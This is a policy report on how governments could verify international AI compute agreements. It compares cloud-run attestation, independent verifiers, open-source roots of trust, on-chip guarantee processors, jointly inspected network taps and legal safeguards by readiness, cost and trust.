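
| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record and sign what they ran | Neither side may trust the other's chip suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined sample the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned equipment |
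| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Results are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other, as they already do | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

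Confidential computing belongs mainly to the first layer, where a verifier could use it to test a model privately. Baker and colleagues like this layer because it gives the clearest view of what a chip has done, but they are much less confident in existing chips. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

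Another proposed way to protect secrets is a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The verifier would supply and operate the computers, so it could trust the results. The inspected country would control the room around them and limit what information left, perhaps to a single pass or fail result. Neither side would have to trust the other's cloud company. They would still need a reliable way to show that the model brought to the cluster was the one the country actually used.

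Several weak layers can together provide strong evidence. If each of the six independently had a 40 percent chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 5 percent of the time. A rival that initially saw a 20 percent chance of a violation would lower that estimate to about 1 percent after six clean results. Independence is a generous assumption, since a state that can corrupt a data centre's sensors may also be good at choosing loyal staff.

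The layers need very different amounts of preparation. Those that rely on people could provide some assurance fairly quickly, because they need no new technology and large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. The number of potential witnesses could shrink as AI does more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues warn that it will probably be possible to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

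*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026), a taxonomy of 20 mechanisms, rates each by how close it is to working and how well it suits different kinds of rules. Cloud billing records and the power to close a customer's account are available now and suit national regulation well, but they get the lowest rating for a multilateral treaty. Neither reaches developers with their own chips.

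The mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. These include counters built into chips to measure computing work, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and switches that disable a chip if its owner breaks the rules. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the on-chip mechanisms and another four years to install them in enough data centres. If work started now, they would be in place between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

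That could be too late. Governments can demand new chip features only while a few companies in friendly countries make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari thinks this leverage might weaken by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. These dates are rough. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so a classified programme could be further ahead.

In the taxonomy, Ansari rates physical inspections and basic power monitoring highly for treaties, and both are available now. A first agreement could begin with these, which would reveal large undeclared sites more reliably than they would show what a declared site was training. For the chips themselves, Ansari proposes a standard like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Even if a state can tamper with its chips, it should not be able to do so without leaving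 traces that an inspector could find.

### What the hyperscalers would gain or lose

Microsoft has written more about international AI governance than the other large cloud companies. Its 2024 book *Global Governance* drew lessons for AI from older institutions, including the IAEA and the UN's aviation agency. The book's goals for AI governance were to manage globally important risks, make national rules compatible and share the benefits of AI widely. Supporting international institutions in this way is a much smaller commitment than letting Chinese inspectors into an American data centre.

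Neither Amazon nor Google appears to have taken a public position on whether foreign governments should inspect its data centres. Demis Hassabis suggested in early 2025, when he led Google DeepMind, that the world might need something like the IAEA to watch for unsafe AI projects. OpenAI went further in 2023, proposing an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems and require audits. Both ideas would involve the cloud companies' data centres, but an AI developer's support for inspections doesn't commit the data centres' owner to allowing them.

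Large cloud companies could gain sales if the checks worked. The US restricts exports of advanced chips partly because it can't see what buyers do with them. Baker and colleagues argue that if governments could verify how a country used its chips, they could relax some of the broad bans and American companies could earn more. A check that many governments accepted might also replace some of the separate national audits that cloud companies have to pass.

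The drawbacks of these checks would depend on what inspectors wanted to see. Declaring the location of a large data centre is a fairly modest concession, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Declarations about use are far more sensitive, because they include model weights and training code. Much of this material belongs to the cloud company's customers, who might move elsewhere if they thought a foreign government could obtain it.

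Inspection could also be a large engineering job. The most precise version of the sensor or network tap might need one device for every AI chip, or millions in total. A device on each rack would be cheaper but less accurate. If the treaty limited training, hyperscalers would lose some of their most valuable rental business, giving them a reason to prefer weak checks even if their government sincerely wanted strong ones.

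Cloud companies would still be useful for detecting violations. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring them to report suspected violations by their customers, since they would probably notice before a foreign inspector did. If inspectors later found a violation that the company had failed to report, they could treat that failure as a sign that the company was involved. A rival government could use this rule without trusting the company, because its own inspectors could look for unreported violations.

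## Checks that do not depend on one cloud company

A government that doubts a cloud company's reports can have someone else judge the evidence, use hardware with a published design, or put its own equipment in the data centre. It can also change the rules so that the cloud company gains less from running the checks. Some of these options mainly reduce lock-in or help smaller providers compete, and only a few could work between rival states.

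### Moving the verifier out of the cloud

The quickest change is to use a verifier run by a company that doesn't own the data centre. Intel runs a free one, Trust Authority, which checks attestations from machines on Azure, Google Cloud or a customer's own premises. Customers can apply the same policy in all of these places, so they have less to rewrite when they move. Trust Authority can now check a confidential virtual machine together with its Nvidia H100 or B200 GPUs, according to its documentation (Intel, 2026).

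Using Intel's verification software reduces lock-in, but it moves trust from the cloud company to a chip maker. Intel makes the processor, certifies its keys and checks the result. Customers can request an audit report showing that the software ran unaltered inside trusted execution environments. But Intel also makes those environments, so the report would not reassure anyone who suspected Intel.

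The service's standard terms (Intel, 2025) do not suit a regulator either. Intel can end the agreement for any reason with written notice, and caps its total liability at $25,000. Customers may not upload content directly related to supporting "law enforcement, national security, military, or foreign policy objectives", which could rule out much of what an AI regulator does. A government could presumably negotiate a better contract, but China probably could not, because Intel does not offer the service to customers residing there.

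An independent verifier can also help small owners of chips. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which Manifold Labs rents out machines belonging to anonymous owners. Each machine receives the key to its encrypted disk only after Intel's service approves the machine, and it repeats the check about every 72 minutes. The paper comes from Manifold and Intel, which both have a commercial interest, but it shows that an owner can produce attestations without a hyperscaler. However, the owner still has physical access to the machine, and every check passes through Manifold's own key service. The paper acknowledges that decentralisation only "redistributes" the trust problem.

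A regulator could instead run its own verifier with open-source software. Kimmich (2024), in *Attestation Libraries for Confidential Computing*, describes Veraison, a set of reusable components for building a verification service, with plug-ins for different kinds of hardware. The regulator would need engineers to assemble and maintain the service. Arm's *Use the verification service* points to a public Veraison verifier run by the software company Linaro, but it serves emulated Arm machines rather than working data centres. Arm's *Deploying Veraison on AWS* explains how to host a private copy on Amazon's cloud. A regulator checking Amazon would want to host its copy elsewhere, which is also possible.

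Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, describe a weakness in the verifier's plug-ins. Each type of confidential hardware has its own evidence format, so the verifier's operator has to keep a plug-in up to date for every one, and a bug in any plug-in can compromise the whole verifier. *TrustMee* proposes that each machine send the checking code along with its evidence. The verifier confirms that a trusted party signed the code, then runs it in a sandbox. The prototype handles AMD and Intel processors. This design would make it easier to switch hardware, but someone still has to decide whose signatures to accept.

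### Chips with a published design

An attestation depends on a root of trust, the key or component that the verifier has to trust without further proof. It is usually a small block of circuitry with a secret design, but two projects publish their designs.

Caliptra is a hardware block that manufacturers build into data centre processors, GPUs and storage devices. Microsoft founded the project with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022. In an older article, *Caliptra*, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require the block in the processors, networking chips and storage controllers they buy for their data centres. According to *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project, anyone can use the design or contribute to it. Outside auditors have also reviewed the circuitry and firmware.

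However, the four founders make up Caliptra's technical committee, which decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. Microsoft and Google together can therefore block a change, or pass one if either chip maker agrees. A smaller GPU cloud can read and use the design but cannot vote on changes to it.

OpenTitan is less dependent on a few companies, though Google has done much of the work. A British nonprofit called lowRISC maintains the design, and anyone may buy the chip or have it made. In *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), Google announced in March that the first version, made by Nuvoton, was shipping in Chromebook laptops. The project had taken seven years to reach that stage. Google expected to deploy the chip in its data centres later in the year.

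A published design helps a regulator find mistakes and deliberate backdoors, but the chip in the server might not match it. One way to find out is to take some chips apart. If a fraction *x* of the chips are altered and inspectors examine *n* at random, their chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − x)ⁿ

If 1 percent of chips were altered, inspectors would need to examine about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Destroying 300 H100s during inspection, at $30,000 each, would cost $9 million. Destroying 300 small security chips would cost far less. This is a good reason to keep the root of trust separate from the AI chip if rival states are going to inspect the root of trust.

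Manufacturers also usually supply the key used to prove each chip's identity. At an October 2026 conference, Google and AMD were due to present a way for data centre operators and their tenants to install their own identity certificates, according to CHIPS Alliance (2026). A regulator could perhaps use the same method to issue certificates to any owner's machines. But the key in each new certificate is tied to the chip's existing identity, so the regulator would still rely on the manufacturer.

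### A public list of approved software

Even with a trustworthy chip, the list of approved software is a weak point if the cloud company keeps it. If the list is in a public append-only log, the company can add entries but can't remove old ones without leaving evidence.

At the same conference, Microsoft and KonaSense were due to present a log for the firmware that manages servers. Manufacturers normally sign this firmware as one large file, so changing any part means signing the whole file again. Under the proposal, each package inside the file would have its own log entry. The server would hash the packages and combine the hashes in pairs until one remained. To prove that a package belongs to the set, it would need to supply only about log₂(*n*) hashes for *n* packages, or about 10 for 1,000.

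This could shorten a regulator's wait after a security fix, because inspectors could review only the package that changed and skip the other 999. A log is also cheap compared with new hardware, and it makes evidence easier to move between clouds if they all use the same one.

### A separate processor beside every AI chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, want to put the checker next to the AI chip, whoever owns it. Their main component is a guarantee processor, a small open-source chip that monitors the AI chip's work. A full version would operate like this:

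1. A manufacturer seals the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor in one case.
2. The guarantee processor sees the data and instructions going to and from the AI chip.
3. The guarantee processors in a cluster exchange signed measurements and add up, for example, the operations used to train a model.
4. They sign a statement that the total was below an agreed limit, without revealing the exact number or the code.
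5. If the rules allow enforcement, they block work that exceeds the limit.
6. If someone tries to open the case, it erases the signing key and may permanently disable the AI chip.

The owner alone could set the rules, or every change could require approval from a group of states. The guarantee processor might also require an update about every three months and stop the AI chip if none arrives. That would let governments respond quickly to new dangers, but it is close to the kill switch that Nvidia opposes. A milder version would only report what the chip did, and would need only a tamper-evident case, which shows signs of interference. Enforcement needs a stronger case that disables the chip when someone tampers with it.

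This would help smaller providers more than any other technical option. A developer with its own data centre could offer the same proof as one that rents from Google. Most of the cost would be per chip, so a GPU cloud would pay about as much per chip-hour as a hyperscaler. In the earlier example, the $20 million compliance programme cost the GPU cloud a hundred times as much per chip-hour as it cost the hyperscaler.

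The drawback is that nobody has built the full system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the devices "conceptual". Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare four ways to get there:

| Version | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software in existing trusted execution environments | Quickest to start | Can't stop an owner from running other software |
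| New firmware for existing chips | Needs no new hardware | Needs the manufacturer's help and may not survive physical attacks |
| Added part, such as a replacement network card | Other companies could make it | Easier to disconnect from the AI chip |
| Built into the AI chip | Best security and access to data | 3.7 to 7.9 years before it displaces older chips in frontier development |

If chip makers started on the built-in version now, it would reach that point between about mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks realistic only for the simpler versions.

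They do not estimate what the devices would cost, but their rough guess is that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent normally, 5 percent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 percent with high-level support. For a $10 billion data centre, 5 percent is $500 million.

Secure cases already exist for smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne found four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. AI chips produce much more heat than these smaller devices. It is also unclear whether any of these cases would stop a determined government. Designers could guard against a compromised guarantee processor by installing several from different manufacturers and comparing their outputs.

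Even a perfect device would miss some kinds of misuse. A model searching for flaws in a bank's software does the same calculations whether its user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them. The devices also can't report on chips that don't have them, so a treaty would still need a way to find hidden data centres.

### Equipment that both sides inspect

Two states could also install monitoring equipment that both have examined, without changing the AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway for the uplink, the connection between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. Taps on the line would capture the traffic so that both sides could check it later.

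Guarding one connection is much easier than guarding thousands of chips. According to Baker and colleagues, a tap between servers has to handle around 100 gigabytes a second, while one between an AI chip and its memory would have to handle terabytes a second and would be very difficult to install. But taps further from the chips reveal less. A tap at the uplink would let inspectors see a chatbot's prompts and answers, but it would miss most of the traffic in a training run because the chips mainly communicate with each other.

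Inspectors could test a declaration by working out from the declared code what the traffic should contain, then comparing this with the samples the tap recorded. They would also have to check that the operator had not installed a second cable.

Jointly inspected equipment addresses distrust between states most directly of these options, because each side can rely on its own examination of the device. It does little to reduce lock-in or market power. The gateway is a schematic design with no public price, so it is far from ready for a treaty inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that some verification research must be done in sequence and so has to begin early. A government that waited for a crisis could not make up all the lost time by spending more.

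### Rules that leave the technology alone

Legal changes could address lock-in and market power sooner, because they don't require new chips. They would do much less to reassure a rival government, which has no reason to trust another country's regulator.

A licence could be open to any data centre owner on equal terms. The law would set out the security requirements and a deadline for decisions, and would bar the regulator from considering an applicant's size or nationality. This would prevent the regulator from reserving the market for the largest cloud companies. Small operators might still find the requirements harder to afford and need shared tools or a fee based on usage.

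A second rule could require evidence in a standard format and make the regulator accept it from any recognised verifier. This would fill a gap in the EU's Data Act, which helps customers move their data to another provider but can't make an AI regulator accept that provider's evidence.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is working on formats for these checks. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a common format for a verifier's verdict. Each verdict identifies the verifier and gives an overall result no better than the worst result for any part of the machine. It can also include the original evidence, so an auditor could repeat the check instead of accepting the verdict.

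According to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* page, a standard format for evidence dates from 2025. The formats for verdicts and reference values were still drafts in late November 2026, as was a scheme for using several verifiers together. The May draft of the verdict format listed Veraison as its only implementation, although TrustMee also produces verdicts in that format. A law could refer to these standards now, but regulators would probably have to accept older formats for a few years.

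A third rule could ban the commercial use of compliance data, and it would need to cover outside verifiers as well as cloud companies. Under its 2025 terms, Intel owns the data it collects about how customers use its verification service, and may use them for any purpose as long as it doesn't reveal to a third party that they belong to a particular customer. These terms are fairly ordinary for software, and there is no sign that Intel has abused them. But the number and timing of checks could reveal how many machines a developer has and when it starts a large job, which would be useful to a chip maker's sales team.

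Governments could also separate the checking unit from the cloud sales business. The unit would have its own managers and budget, its staff would earn no bonuses from sales, and it would report problems directly to the regulator. This would be cheaper than forcing the company to sell the unit, but the staff would still work for the same shareholders. The separation would give reasonable protection against a sales manager who wants a favour, but less against a chief executive who wants one.

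Accredited independent laboratories could test equipment and inspect sites. The US already requires such a laboratory to test some chips before they go to China. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes the German institute's tests of OpenTitan, which led the designers to strengthen the chip. The laboratory holds a certification for security testing, but Fraunhofer has also joined the OpenTitan coalition as a partner. A regulator might prefer to choose the laboratory itself and pay it from a common fund, so that the tester doesn't depend on the company it tests. Rival states could each have their own laboratory examine the same design.

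### How the options compare

| Option | Whom a regulator has to trust | Readiness in late 2026 | Main cost | Problem it helps most with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company runs the checks | The cloud company and its chip suppliers | Available for single machines | Dependence on the provider | None of the three |
| Chip maker's verifier | The chip maker | Available | Free, with paid support | Lock-in |
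| Regulator's own open verifier | Its own engineers and the chip makers' keys | Components available | Engineers and updates | Lock-in |
| Open root of trust | The manufacturer, unless inspectors sample the chips | Shipping in some products | New chips and testing | Lock-in, and part of the distrust between states |
| Public software log | Whoever reviews the software | Proposed for server firmware | Low | Lock-in |
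| Guarantee processor | The makers of the processor and case | Mostly on paper | Unknown, paid with each chip | Advantage to large providers, and distrust between states |
| Jointly inspected equipment | Each side's own inspectors | On paper | Unknown | Distrust between states |
| Legal rules and laboratories | The regulator and laboratories | Possible now, though some standards are drafts | Staff and test fees | Lock-in and advantage to large providers |

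A regulator could combine these options. For example, it could run an open verifier on chips with a published root of trust and accept the verdicts under a licence open to every owner.

### Starting now or waiting

The main objection to the alternatives is that governments could spend years developing them while nobody checks anything. Cloud companies can already identify customers and produce attestations for single machines, and a rough check may be much better than none. The usual reply is that an interim system tends to become permanent. Once customers have built their systems around a large cloud company's tools, they and the company will resist a change.

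Much depends on the chance of getting stuck with the provider's checks. Suppose someone attempts one violation a year, the provider's checks catch 40 percent of attempts, and a better system that catches 90 percent will be ready in five years.

| Expected violations caught | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the better system | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Start with the provider, then replace it | 6.5 | 15.5 |
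| Start with the provider and never replace it | 4 | 8 |

Over ten years, starting with the provider is the better choice unless the chance of getting stuck with it is above 80 percent. Over 20 years, that threshold falls to about 27 percent. A government that expects AI to be most dangerous in the next few years therefore has less reason to worry about getting stuck than one designing a regime for decades.

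There is good evidence that the alternatives take a long time. OpenTitan took seven years to reach a product, and the IETF is still working on formats more than three years after it published its general framework for attestation. But this doesn't show that pursuing the alternatives would delay simpler checks. The US failed to finish its customer identification rule even though that rule needed no new hardware.

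Supporters of the alternatives mostly don't ask governments to wait. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends developing simpler licensing mechanisms for chips in parallel. Petrie and colleagues would start with existing confidential computing, protected by locks, seals and cameras, and let governments require it for some data centres. States could later extend its use to a treaty while developing something more trustworthy. The researchers accept that the first version would have flaws, and say that simpler methods such as inspections and whistleblower rewards might make the guarantee devices unnecessary if the main states trust each other enough.

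The evidence that temporary regimes become permanent is weaker. Some US agencies kept paying for Microsoft's security tools after the free trial, and FedRAMP's slow approval process lasted more than a decade. But FedRAMP changed quickly once the government decided to fix it, and the government dropped the Diffusion Rule before most companies had to comply. These few cases suggest a regime is harder to replace after customers have invested in it, but nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with AI or cloud rules.

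A government could lower the risk by setting an expiry date for the provider-run checks and accepting evidence from outside verifiers from the start. A credible replacement would need to be ready by that date, since a legislature choosing between the old checks and no checks would probably renew the old ones.
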